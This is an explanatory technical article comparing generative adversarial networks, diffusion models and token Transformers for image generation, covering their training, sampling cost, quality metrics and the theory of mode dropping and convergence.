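# Diffusion models and Transformer image generators compared with generative adversarial networks

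## How the three kinds of image generator work

An image generator is a neural network that trains on a large collection of pictures and then produces new, similar ones. Its input is random numbers, usually together with a class label ("flamingo") or a written prompt. A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs the generator with a second network that learns to tell real pictures from generated ones, and the second network's output serves as the generator's training signal. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that has been added to pictures, and makes a new picture by starting from pure noise. A token Transformer turns pictures into sequences of symbols from a fixed vocabulary and learns to predict the symbols, much as a language model predicts words. The survey *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) also covers normalizing flows and variational autoencoders, and the newer systems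 use autoencoders as a component.

The GAN came first, in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014). Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the diffusion idea in 2015, but it yielded no high-quality pictures until *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) introduced a simpler way to train diffusion models. Token Transformers reached high resolution at almost the same time. *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) described VQGAN, and *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) presented OpenAI's DALL-E, which worked from written prompts. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) reported that diffusion models scored better than the best GANs on ImageNet, the standard test set of about 1.28 million labelled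 photographs in 1,000 classes.

Much of this research uses colour pictures 256 pixels on a side. Such a picture has 65,536 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 196,608 numbers. The three kinds of generator differ in how they turn random input into these numbers.

### Generative adversarial networks

The generator in a GAN takes a list of random numbers and turns it into a picture. The discriminator takes a picture and returns one number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the picture came from the training set. Goodfellow and colleagues likened the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Training alternates between two updates:

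1. The training program draws a batch of real photographs and runs the generator to get a batch of fakes. It adjusts the discriminator's weights so that the output rises on the photographs and falls on the fakes.
2. The program runs the generator again, passes the new fakes through the discriminator, and adjusts the generator's weights so that the discriminator's output rises.

The generator can be updated because both networks are differentiable. The program can use the discriminator's output to compute which small change to each pixel would make the fake look more real, and then adjust the generator's weights accordingly. The generator never receives real photographs. As the overview *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) stresses, it learns about real pictures only through the discriminator.

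In symbols, with $x$ for a real photograph, $z$ for the random input, $G$ for the generator and $D$ for the discriminator, the contest is

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

Used as written, the formula works badly early in training, because the first fakes are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty and the generator gets almost no correction signal. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$, which has the same end point and gives a much stronger signal early on. In theory, training ends when the fakes have exactly the same distribution as the real pictures and the discriminator returns ½ for everything. In practice, the two networks have to stay in step, because a generator that trains too far ahead of its discriminator can settle on a narrow range of outputs. This is one cause of mode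 dropping, a notorious problem with GANs in which whole kinds of picture are missing from the output.

Later GANs keep the alternating training but change the scoring. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, score each fake relative to a real picture rather than on its own. They also add a penalty that stops the discriminator's output from changing too steeply around real or fake pictures. After training, the discriminator is no longer needed, and the generator makes each picture in a single run from a fresh list of random numbers.

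### Diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from a procedure for ruining pictures. Ho and colleagues ruin theirs in 1,000 steps, each of which shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise (an independent bell-curve random number for every value). Because the sum of many such doses is again Gaussian noise, the program can jump straight to any step $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

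Here $x_0$ is the clean picture, $\epsilon$ is noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. With the schedule Ho and colleagues chose, the picture's weight in this mixture is about 0.28 at step 500 and about 0.006 at step 1,000, when the picture is no longer visible.

Training is then a regression problem. The program takes a photograph, picks a step $t$ at random, and mixes in the amount of noise $\epsilon$ set for that step. It gives the network the noisy picture $x_t$ and the step number. The network returns its estimate of the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, and the loss is the mean-squared error $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) \rVert^2$. The correct answer is always available because the program added the noise itself, and there is no competing network to change the target during training.

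A diffusion network learns to generate pictures by estimating the noise added to them. Because the noisy picture is known, any estimate of the noise determines an estimate of the clean picture. *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) shows formally that reducing the error on the noise is equivalent to reducing the error on the clean picture. At a given noise level, the two squared errors differ only by a constant factor. The choice of training target can still matter. Ho and colleagues got worse pictures in early trials when the network predicted the clean image directly. They got their best pictures by dropping the weights that likelihood theory assigns to the different steps, which shifted the emphasis of training from nearly clean pictures to very noisy ones.

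Sampling runs the ruin backwards. It begins with a full frame of pure noise, $x_{1000}$, and repeats one operation:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - c_t\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z,\qquad c_t=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

At each step, the network estimates the noise, $\hat\epsilon$, and the sampler subtracts a small part of that estimate, $c_t\,\hat\epsilon$. The sampler then divides the result by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, the factor by which step $t$ of the noising process shrank the pixel values, and adds a little fresh noise, $\sigma_t z$, except at the last step. Removing all the noise at once would produce a blur, because near-pure noise is compatible with many photographs and their average minimises the squared error. Small steps allow the layout to form first and the details later.

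A thousand passes per picture is slow, and researchers soon cut the number. *Exploiting the Signal-Leak Bias in Diffusion Models* (2023) describes a cut from 1,000 to 50 as typical of accelerated samplers. Dhariwal and Nichol mostly used 250, and found that 25 were enough to match the leading GAN of the day on FID, a quality score explained below. Flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models, mix picture and noise along a straight line and sample by solving a differential equation. Kilian, Jampani and Zettlemoyer use a flow model with 50 steps in *Computational Tradeoffs in Image Synthesis* (2024) and call it diffusion.

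### Token Transformers

A Transformer relates every element of a sequence to every other, which suits it to long-range structure, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the sequence length. This makes it impractical to process a 256 by 256 picture as a sequence of 65,536 pixels. Esser and colleagues avoided this problem by using a tokenizer to translate the picture into a much shorter sequence. An encoder network shrinks the picture to a small grid of vectors, and the tokenizer replaces each vector with the index of the nearest entry in a learned codebook. A decoder network rebuilds the picture from those entries. In VQGAN, the grid for a picture of this size is 16 by 16 and the codebook usually has 1,024 entries, so the picture becomes 256 whole numbers of ten bits each. These take up 320 bytes, compared with 196,608 for the raw pixels.

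Compression at that rate loses detail. Ramesh and colleagues used a finer grid for DALL-E, 32 by 32 with a codebook of 8,192 entries, and still found that their tokenizer sometimes lost or distorted the texture of a cat's fur, the writing on a shopfront and thin lines in an illustration. A Transformer trained on a tokenizer's output cannot produce detail that the tokenizer cannot restore.

Training has two stages, as Shirvani explains. The tokenizer is trained first, then frozen while a Transformer is trained on the token sequences. Families of token models differ in the order in which the Transformer fills the grid.

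**Next-token prediction** uses the same method as language models. The Transformer reads the grid of tokens row by row and factorises the probability of the whole sequence as $p(s) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i})$. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct next token. To sample, the model draws one token at a time and appends each to the sequence before drawing the next, so VQGAN needs 256 passes for one picture. DALL-E puts up to 256 text tokens before its 1,024 image tokens and models them all as a single sequence.

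Row-by-row order is arbitrary for a picture, though. Each patch borders four others, but flattening the grid puts some neighbours far apart in the sequence. A row-by-row model also cannot fill in the top of a picture given the bottom.

**Masked-token prediction** fills in an image's tokens in no fixed order. *MaskGIT* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaces a random share of the tokens with a blank symbol during training, and the Transformer predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on all sides. Sampling starts with all 256 positions blank. At each pass the model predicts a token for every blank position, keeps the most probable predictions, and blanks the rest again. The early passes keep few tokens, so about 180 of the 256 positions are still blank halfway through. Eight passes complete the image. In *MaskGIT*'s tests, quality peaked at 8 to 12 passes and then declined. The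 method assumes that many of the remaining tokens are independent of each other given those already in place, so the model can draw them together. *Muse* (2023), a text-to-image model of the same type, states this assumption explicitly. It takes 24 passes for its 256 tokens, then 8 more in a second model that fills a larger grid of 4,096 tokens at higher resolution.

**Next-scale prediction** generates a picture from coarse to fine. Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Autoregressive Modeling*, encode each picture as a stack of token grids, from a single token up to 16 by 16, with each grid recording what the coarser ones left out. Their model, VAR, predicts one whole grid per pass, conditioned on all the coarser grids, and finishes in 10 passes. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) finds that the later scales add the local evidence that makes a thing recognisable,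 such as the details of a face. Using several grids makes the sequence longer. The training totals that Tian and colleagues report (305 billion tokens over 350 rounds of ImageNet) imply about 680 tokens per picture, rather than the 256 in the finest grid alone. *Learning to Expand Images for Efficient Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2025) lists the added computation and memory as the method's main drawbacks.

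### Latent diffusion, and the discriminator inside the autoencoder

A tokenizer is one kind of autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses a picture into a smaller code and restores it. An autoencoder's code need not be discrete. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, applied the same two-stage plan to diffusion. They reported that the strongest models running diffusion on raw pixels took 150 to 1,000 GPU-days to train, and about five days to generate 50,000 samples on one processor, or roughly nine seconds a picture. Most of that computation went on detail too fine to see. So they trained an autoencoder first, ran the noising and denoising procedure on its codes (the "latents"), and used a single pass of the decoder at the end to turn the code into pixels. In a typical setting, used by Kilian and colleagues, a 256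 by 256 picture becomes a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers at each point. That makes 4,096 numbers, a forty-eighth as many as in the original.

An autoencoder trained with squared error alone restores blurry pictures. Shirvani explains the reason in the case of variational autoencoders: where the code leaves a detail open, the mean of the possibilities minimises the expected error. The common remedy comes from GANs. Esser and colleagues trained VQGAN's tokenizer with a perceptual loss, which compares pictures in the features of another network, and with a discriminator trained to distinguish patches of restored pictures from patches of real ones. The "GAN" in the name refers to this discriminator. Rombach and colleagues adopted this approach for latent diffusion, and Tian and colleagues include the same adversarial term in the loss for VAR's tokenizer. The adversarial term is common but not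 necessary, since Ramesh and colleagues trained DALL-E's tokenizer by maximising a bound on likelihood instead.

Diffusion has not simply replaced adversarial training, because latent diffusion models use both. The denoising network determines what is in the picture and where, while the decoder, trained against a discriminator, renders details such as fur and foliage. Kilian and colleagues tested how much the autoencoder matters by training the same diffusion model on several of them. The autoencoder's quality had a large and consistent effect on measured realism, but its effect on how well the pictures matched their prompts shrank as training went on.

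### Training objective and architecture

"GAN" refers to a training objective and "Transformer" to an architecture, although people often contrast them as if they were the same kind of thing. The objective determines what the loss rewards, and the architecture determines how the layers connect. Adversarial training, denoising and token prediction are objectives, while convolutional networks and Transformers are architectures. A convolutional network computes each point from nearby points, using the same small filter everywhere, while a Transformer lets every point draw on every other. Nearly any training objective can be used with either architecture.

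Ho and colleagues, and later Rombach and colleagues, built their diffusion models on the U-Net, a mostly convolutional network. Later diffusion models, including DiT, replaced the U-Net with a Transformer but kept the denoising loss. Token prediction also works with both kinds of network. Esser and colleagues trained a Transformer and a convolutional network, PixelSNAIL, on the same tokens. The Transformer predicted them better on every dataset they tried, although PixelSNAIL trained about twice as fast. Huang and colleagues use a modern convolutional network for their GAN, but a GAN's generator can also be a Transformer, because Goodfellow and colleagues required only that it be differentiable.

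The training objective does not dictate the architecture, so Kilian and colleagues could run diffusion, masked-token prediction and next-token prediction on Transformers of matching depth and width. The autoencoder can also stay fixed while the rest changes. *Scaling the Codebook Size of VQGAN to 100,000* (2024) used one tokenizer with a next-token Transformer, a diffusion model, a diffusion Transformer and a flow model, and all four improved with it. When a new system beats an old one, the cause may therefore be the objective, the architecture, the autoencoder or model size, and a single score cannot separate their effects.

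### One picture, counted

The table shows how systems from each family generate a 256 by 256 picture. "Passes" are runs of the main network. Systems with an autoencoder also run its decoder once.

| System | Objective | What the network works on | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN of 2019 | adversarial | pixels, no tokens | 1 |
| Ho and colleagues | denoising | 196,608 pixel values | 1,000 |
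| ADM, from Dhariwal and Nichol | denoising | 196,608 pixel values | 250 |
| Latent diffusion in Kilian and colleagues | denoising | 4,096 latent values | 50 |
| VQGAN | next token | 256 tokens | 256 |
| DALL-E | next token | 1,024 tokens | 1,024 |
| MaskGIT | masked token | 256 tokens | 8 |
| VAR | next scale | about 680 tokens in 10 grids | 10 |

The number of passes is a poor measure of total computation, because passes differ in size. A next-token model can store its intermediate results for earlier tokens, so each new pass has to process only one new token. Kilian and colleagues point out that generating the whole sequence then takes about as much arithmetic as one full pass over it. Their largest next-token model needs about 3.7 trillion operations per picture, while their largest diffusion model needs 4.5 trillion for each of its 50 steps, or about sixty times as much in total. Waiting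 time also depends on how much work can be done in parallel. Tokens that depend on each other must be generated one after another, even if the processor has spare capacity, while a denoising pass handles the whole grid at once. Chang and colleagues put the time to generate a 32 by 32 grid token by token at 30 seconds on one GPU.

Tian and colleagues compare how long each model takes to generate a picture, though some of the times come from other papers, so they are only roughly comparable. If VAR's largest model takes 1 unit of time, the fastest GAN takes 0.3, MaskGIT takes 0.5, a large VQGAN takes 24, and DiT, with 250 passes, takes 45.

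Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of tokens. Going from 256 by 256 to 512 by 512 raises VQGAN's count from 256 passes to 1,024, while MaskGIT's rises from 8 to 12 and a GAN's stays at 1.

### Photorealism, variety and resolution

Photorealism here means that a single generated picture could pass for a photograph. Variety means that the generator's pictures, taken together, range as widely as real ones. For example, its flamingos should appear in flight, asleep, in flocks and partly out of frame, rather than in nearly the same picture each time. Resolution is the number of pixels. It is the easiest of the three to state and to overrate, since many systems make a small picture and enlarge it with a second network, and a large picture can still lack real detail.

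Researchers mostly measure realism and variety by passing real and generated pictures through a network trained to classify photographs and comparing the network's internal features for the two sets. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the distance between the two sets of features, usually calculated with 50,000 generated pictures, and lower is better. Poor realism and poor variety both raise the FID, while precision and recall measure them separately. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall within the region the real ones occupy, and recall is the share of real pictures that fall within the region the generated ones occupy. A generator that always returned the same flawless picture would have a precision near 1 and a recall near 0. Dhariwal and Nichol, who relied on all of these scores, called them an imperfect proxy for human judgement.

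Most generators also have a dial that trades variety for realism after training is over. In a GAN it is truncation: one draws the random input only from the middle of its range, where the generator has had most practice, and gets cleaner and more typical pictures. In a diffusion model it is guidance. Dhariwal and Nichol trained a separate classifier on noisy pictures and, at each denoising step, nudged the picture in the direction that raised the classifier's probability for the wanted label. A later form needs no classifier. During training the program withholds the label or prompt some of the time (10% in Kilian and colleagues), so that one network learns to work with and without it. At each sampling step the network runs both ways, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

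$$x_g = (1+w)\,x_c - w\,x_u,$$

where $x_c$ is the result with the prompt, $x_u$ the result without it, and $w$ the strength. Guidance of this kind doubles the work per step, so 50 steps mean 100 evaluations of the network. The same formula works on the token probabilities of a Transformer, and Kilian and colleagues use it for all three of their objectives.

Token models have further settings, such as one that limits each draw to the most likely tokens. Another option is to generate many images and keep the best. For each DALL-E sample they compared with earlier systems, Ramesh and colleagues generated 512 candidates and kept the one that a separate network scored as the best fit for the caption. A published FID or precision figure therefore describes a model at one setting, and the same weights at another setting can produce images that look more realistic but vary less, or the reverse.

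## Theory: why GANs lose variety and the others tend not to

The penalty for leaving out a whole kind of picture has no upper limit under likelihood training, which token Transformers use exactly and diffusion models approximately, but it is capped under adversarial training. This difference explains part of the GANs' loss of variety. The rest comes from the contest between the two networks, which may not converge and can stall while the generator still leaves out much of the data.

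### What each objective rewards

The usual measure of the gap between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)=\sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. The order matters because KL(data, model) averages over real pictures, while KL(model, data) averages over generated ones.

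A next-token Transformer minimises KL(data, model), because its loss, the average negative log-probability of the training sequences, equals that divergence plus a constant that depends only on the data. The likelihood is exact, but it is the likelihood of a token sequence, not of a picture. Even a perfect token model would therefore reproduce the distribution of the training pictures only as the tokenizer reconstructs them. Masked-token models have no exact likelihood of this sort, since they draw several tokens at once as if the tokens were independent.

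Diffusion models minimise a weighted version of a bound on the likelihood. Apart from a separate term for the last denoising step, the bound is

$$-\ln p(x_0)\;\le\; C+\sum_t w_t\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2,\qquad w_t=\frac{(1-\alpha_t)^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\alpha_t\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)}.$$

Ho and colleagues dropped the weights $w_t$. The weights don't affect the best possible prediction at each noise level, so dropping them matters only because real networks have limited capacity.

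Dividing the noise estimate by $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ gives an estimate of the score, the direction in which the probability of a noisy picture rises fastest. The guarantees for diffusion sampling depend on how accurate this estimate is.

For GANs, Goodfellow and colleagues worked out what the contest amounts to when the discriminator is ideal. Against a fixed generator with distribution $p_g$, the best discriminator returns

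$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}.$$

Putting this back into the loss leaves the generator to minimise

$$-\ln 4+2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}},p_g).$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average of the KL divergences of the two distributions from their equal mixture. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) concludes that a GAN does not maximise likelihood even in this ideal setting. The minimum, $-\ln 4$, occurs only when the generator's distribution equals the data's, so a GAN that reached it would lose no variety. Variety therefore depends on how the loss penalises a generator that only partly matches the data.

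### A data set with two kinds of picture

If half the training pictures show cats and half show dogs, and the model generates only dogs, with the same distribution as the training dogs, then an equal mixture of training and generated pictures is three-quarters dogs and one-quarter cats.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| KL(data, model), the likelihood penalty | ½ ln(½ ÷ 1) + ½ ln(½ ÷ 0) | infinite |
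| KL(model, data), or reverse KL | 1 × ln(1 ÷ ½) | 0.69 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | ½ × 0.144 + ½ × 0.288 | 0.22 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence has a maximum of ln 2, or 0.69, which it reaches when two distributions have nothing in common. Losing half the data gives a divergence of less than a third of that. *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2018) explains the infinite entry: the likelihood is a product over all training examples, so a density near zero at any one of them sharply lowers the product.

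In practice, the strength of the correction matters more than whether the loss becomes infinite. If the model makes cats with a small probability $q$, we can measure that strength by how steeply each loss falls as the log-odds of a cat rise. For likelihood, the slope is ½ − $q$, which is greatest when the model makes almost no cats. For the GAN loss with an ideal discriminator, the slope shrinks as $q$ does. At one cat per thousand pictures, the slope is 0.499 for likelihood and 0.006 for the GAN loss. Every cat in the training set contributes to the likelihood signal, whereas a GAN's generator gets a signal only from the pictures it makes, and hardly any of those are cats.

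The example shows that likelihood training rules out a model that completely omits something in the data, while the ideal GAN loss can come fairly close to its minimum with half the data missing. It does not show that diffusion and token models cover everything. A model that made one cat per million pictures would have a likelihood penalty of only 6.2. A VQGAN-style Transformer incurs a larger penalty, 6.9, if it guesses just one of its 256 tokens at random from the 1,024 possible values. A model can therefore score well on likelihood and still produce rare things much less often than it should.

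Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026) note in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* that a diffusion model that exactly minimised its loss on a finite training set would only reproduce the training pictures, so a model can generate new pictures only if its network does not reach that minimum.

Guidance then reduces variety by design. A guided diffusion model does not sample from the distribution it learned. It also does not sample from the sharpened version that the guidance formula seems to describe, because the guided scores at different noise levels do not belong to any single distribution. The theory of the training loss therefore describes the unguided model, although most of the pictures users see are made with guidance. Mirafzali and Marinescu collect analyses of simple cases in which guidance pushes samples towards the extremes of a class, raising a classifier's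 confidence while reducing diversity. They also cite a method that avoids this loss of diversity by guiding the model with a weaker version of itself.

### Whether the divergence is to blame

A common explanation infers mode dropping directly from the table, reasoning that GANs drop modes because they minimise a divergence that penalises missing modes only lightly. *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* (2019), a survey, defends a version of this argument. With an ideal discriminator, the usual generator objective of maximising $\log D(G(z))$ is equivalent to minimising reverse KL minus a Jensen–Shannon term. The survey argues that reverse KL, which penalises missing modes only lightly, dominates because the Jensen–Shannon term is bounded. It concludes that no change of architecture can solve the problem and that the loss needs redesigning.

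Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) argues that a defect in the training procedure, rather than the choice of divergence, makes GANs lose modes. GANs trained to minimise an approximation of KL(data, model), the likelihood divergence, still made sharp pictures from a small number of modes. GANs also often settle on fewer modes than their capacity allows, whereas minimising the reverse divergence, KL(model, data), favours covering as many modes as the model can fit. Goodfellow had earlier believed that the divergence was the cause.

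Goodfellow's case is stronger because it rests on the behavior of trained GANs, while the survey's derivation assumes an ideal discriminator that no one has in practice. *Unifying GANs and Score-Based Diffusion as Generative Particle Models* (Franceschi, Gartrell and colleagues, 2023) also supports his case. It showed that the sampler of an early score-based diffusion model moves its samples in the direction that reduces KL(model, data), the same divergence to which the survey attributes GANs' loss of variety. In the paper's account, a diffusion model moves each sample independently during generation, whereas a GAN moves its samples during training, and because they all come from one network, an update that shifts one picture shifts others too. The survey was still right that a different loss could help, but the change that worked was not a change of divergence.

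### Circling, and the single boundary

Ordinary training goes downhill on one loss. A GAN has two networks with opposed aims, and a step that improves one can undo the progress of the other. Goodfellow's tutorial illustrates this with a game in which one player controls a number $x$ and tries to lower the product $xy$, while the other controls $y$ and tries to raise it. The equilibrium is at $x=y=0$. If both follow their gradients in very small steps, then

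$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-y,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x,$$

and the pair circles the equilibrium for ever at a constant distance. With simultaneous steps of any finite size, it spirals outwards.

GANs can also lose variety during training. The tutorial shows a GAN trained on separate clusters arranged in a ring. It produces one cluster at a time and moves to another whenever the discriminator learns to reject the current one. The order in which the two networks respond to each other helps to explain this. The theory assumes that the discriminator responds fully to each generator. If the generator instead responds fully to a fixed discriminator, it does best by turning every random input into the one picture that the discriminator rates most real. Simultaneous gradient descent, in which both networks take a small step at the same time, does not clearly favour either order, but Goodfellow observed that it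 often behaves like the second.

Even without circling, training can get stuck. In *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020) traced this to the classic loss scoring real and fake pictures separately, which allows one decision boundary to serve for all of them. The generator lowers its loss by pushing its fakes just across the boundary. The discriminator then shifts the boundary, the generator moves its fakes again, and they can end up crowded around one part of the data.

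Their smallest case has two real points and two generated ones, with the discriminator always at its best. On their scale, half that of the formula above, the generator's loss takes these values:

| State of the two generated points | Classic loss | Pairing loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither matches a real point | 0 | 0 |
| One matches, the other is astray | −0.347 | −0.347 |
| Both sit on the same real point | −0.477 | −0.347 |
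| Each matches a different real point | −0.693 | −0.693 |

Under the classic loss, a generator with both points on the same target must move one away to reach the other target, which first raises the loss from −0.477 to −0.347. The loss in the collapsed state is 0.216 above the optimum, a gap equal to the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the cats-and-dogs example. Sun and colleagues proved that the classic loss has $n^n-n!$ such traps for $n$ distinct real points. With ten points, 9,996,371,200 of the 10 billion ways to place every fake on a real point are traps.

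Under a pairing loss, which scores each fake against a particular real picture, the collapsed state has the same loss as a state with one point astray, so the generator can leave collapse without raising the loss. Sun and colleagues proved that from any starting position, there is a path to the optimum along which the loss never rises. They proved this for points that can move freely, and extended it to neural networks under extra assumptions about what the networks can represent. Gradient descent may still fail to find such a path.

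### Counting duplicates

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, found direct evidence of poor variety using the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. By the same reasoning, a generator with $N$ equally likely pictures should produce a duplicate in a batch of roughly $\sqrt N$. They drew a batch, had a program pick out the 20 or so most similar pairs, and checked those by eye for near-duplicates.

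The first test used DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, trained on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. A batch of about 400 generated faces had at least a 50% chance of containing a duplicate, which implies fewer than about 160,000 distinct faces. ALI, a GAN that trains an encoder alongside the generator, needed batches of 1,000 to reach the same chance, which implies about a million. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the best GAN of the time produced duplicates in batches of 50 cars or frogs, but only in batches of 500 for birds or ships. The duplicates did not resemble their nearest training pictures, so the GANs were generating a limited number of new images rather than copying training pictures.

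The theory behind the test is a proof by Arora and colleagues that a generator can come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible loss against a discriminator of size $n$ with only about $n\log n/\varepsilon^2$ distinct pictures. A discriminator of limited capacity cannot distinguish a large enough stock of pictures from endless variety. When Arora and Zhang enlarged DCGAN's discriminator, the estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion and then levelled off. They called this a crude first test. Adding an encoder does not solve the problem in principle. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), a review, reports a later theorem that BiGAN, which has the same architecture as ALI, can reach a near-perfect loss with a small stock of pictures.

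The test cannot distinguish low variety overall from frequent repetition of one picture. A generator that made one picture a tenth of the time and was endlessly varied otherwise would fail within about 20 samples, though Arora and Zhang reasonably count that as a fault too. They also tried the test on variational autoencoders, which train on a likelihood bound, but the faces were too blurry for anyone to tell whether two were the same. Their results establish that well-known GANs of 2017 had low variety, but not how likelihood-trained models of the time would have done, which is the comparison that matters most here.

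### The relativistic loss and its proof

Huang and colleagues set out to fix the traps and the circling together. For the traps they took the pairing loss, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau had introduced as the relativistic pairing GAN. Here $D$ is a raw score, not a probability, and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$:

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\ln\sigma\big(D(x)-D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

The loss depends only on the difference between a real picture's score and a fake picture's score. The discriminator therefore in effect keeps a boundary near every real picture, and the generator no longer benefits from getting its fakes to score above one common threshold.

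Pairing alone does not stop the circling. Huang and colleagues proved this with the simplest possible GAN: the real data are a single point at 0, the generator is a point at $\theta$, and the discriminator is a straight line of slope $\psi$. Under continuous training $\theta^2+\psi^2$ never changes, so the system goes round in circles exactly as in Goodfellow's game. Their remedy is a pair of penalties on the steepness of the discriminator, R1 at real pictures and R2 at fakes:

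$$R_1=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\lVert\nabla_x D(x)\rVert^2,\qquad R_2=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\lVert\nabla_x D(x)\rVert^2.$$

The penalties flatten the discriminator's slope, which would otherwise push the generator away again once it matched the data. In the one-point example, they act like friction, so training spirals inward instead of circling.

The general proof adapts the method that Mescheder and colleagues used for the classic loss. It linearises training around the solution and shows that every eigenvalue of the resulting matrix has a negative real part, so small deviations die away. The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly, that the discriminator is flat around the data at the solution, and that it is strong enough to detect any departure from the solution. Under these conditions, and with a small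 enough learning rate, training that starts near the solution converges to it at a linear rate or faster. Because the proof covers only local convergence, it does not guarantee convergence for a generator that starts from random weights, as every real one does.

Huang and colleagues showed how much that gap matters by training the same small network with four losses on StackedMNIST. Each picture combines three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 equally common combinations, and a digit classifier is used to count how many of them a generator produces. The divergence in the table is KL(model, data).

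| Loss | Combinations produced | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic, R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Classic, R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic, R1 only | training diverged | – |
| Classic, R1 only | training diverged | – |

In theory R1 alone is enough for local convergence, but both runs without R2 broke down early. With the relativistic loss, no penalty strength between 0.1 and 100 prevented this. The discriminator's slope exploded on the fakes, where R1 does not apply. Using both penalties made training stable, and the relativistic loss then restored the missing combinations. The classic GAN lost more variety than its count of 693 combinations shows, because it produced them unevenly. An even spread over 693 would give a divergence of 0.37. The measured 0.927 corresponds to an even spread over only about 396, compared with 925 for the relativistic loss.

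This is good evidence that mode dropping is not inherent in adversarial training. With their full-sized network, Huang and colleagues again covered all 1,000 combinations and lowered the divergence to 0.029, whereas StyleGAN2, a leading GAN of 2020, had covered 940 combinations with a divergence of 0.42. However, digits are an easy case because their modes are equally common and clearly separated. Photographs have many rare subjects with no clear boundaries between them, and on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels the model's recall was slightly below that of many diffusion models.

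### What theory guarantees for diffusion

Diffusion has a stronger theorem, with one large condition attached. Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling is as easy as learning the score*, bounded the total variation distance between the sampler's output and the data. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of pictures. It bears directly on variety: a generator that never made a kind of picture with a 5% share of the data would be at a distance of at least 0.05. Up to constant factors, the bound is

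$$\mathrm{TV}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{K}\,e^{-T}+\big(L\sqrt{dh}+Lmh\big)\sqrt T+\varepsilon_{\text{score}}\sqrt T.$$

The first term arises because sampling starts from pure noise, while the real noising process, run for a time $T$, leaves a faint trace of the picture. $K$ is the KL divergence between the data and pure noise. The second term comes from moving in steps of size $h$ in $d$ dimensions, where $m$ is the typical size of a data point. The third term is the network's error.

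The theorem assumes that the data have a finite average squared size, that the true score changes no faster than a rate $L$ at any noise level, and that the network's squared error, averaged over noisy data, is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{score}}^2$. The data may form several clusters. Earlier results either needed assumptions that ruled out strongly separated modes or gave bounds that grew exponentially with dimension.

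Under these assumptions, about $L^2d/\varepsilon^2$ steps bring the output within $\varepsilon$ of the data, provided the score is accurate to about $\varepsilon$. For a 256 by 256 picture, with $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this bound gives about 20 million steps, whereas Dhariwal and Nichol used 250. The theorem shows that sampling is feasible but does not explain why so few steps are enough. Later work has narrowed the gap. Mirafzali and Marinescu describe results in which the number of steps depends on the data's intrinsic dimension (the number of directions in which the pictures vary) rather than the number of pixels.

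The smoothness assumption fails if real photographs occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pictures, as many researchers suppose. Chen and colleagues handle that case by stopping the sampler slightly early. They then need to assume only that the data's pixel values are bounded, which is always true, but the guarantee applies to a slightly noisy version of the data and needs many more steps. Mirafzali and Marinescu cite a counterexample showing that a score that is accurate on average is not enough for samplers that add no fresh noise, which include many of the fast ones. The known guarantees for these samplers also require limits on how much the error changes from point to point.

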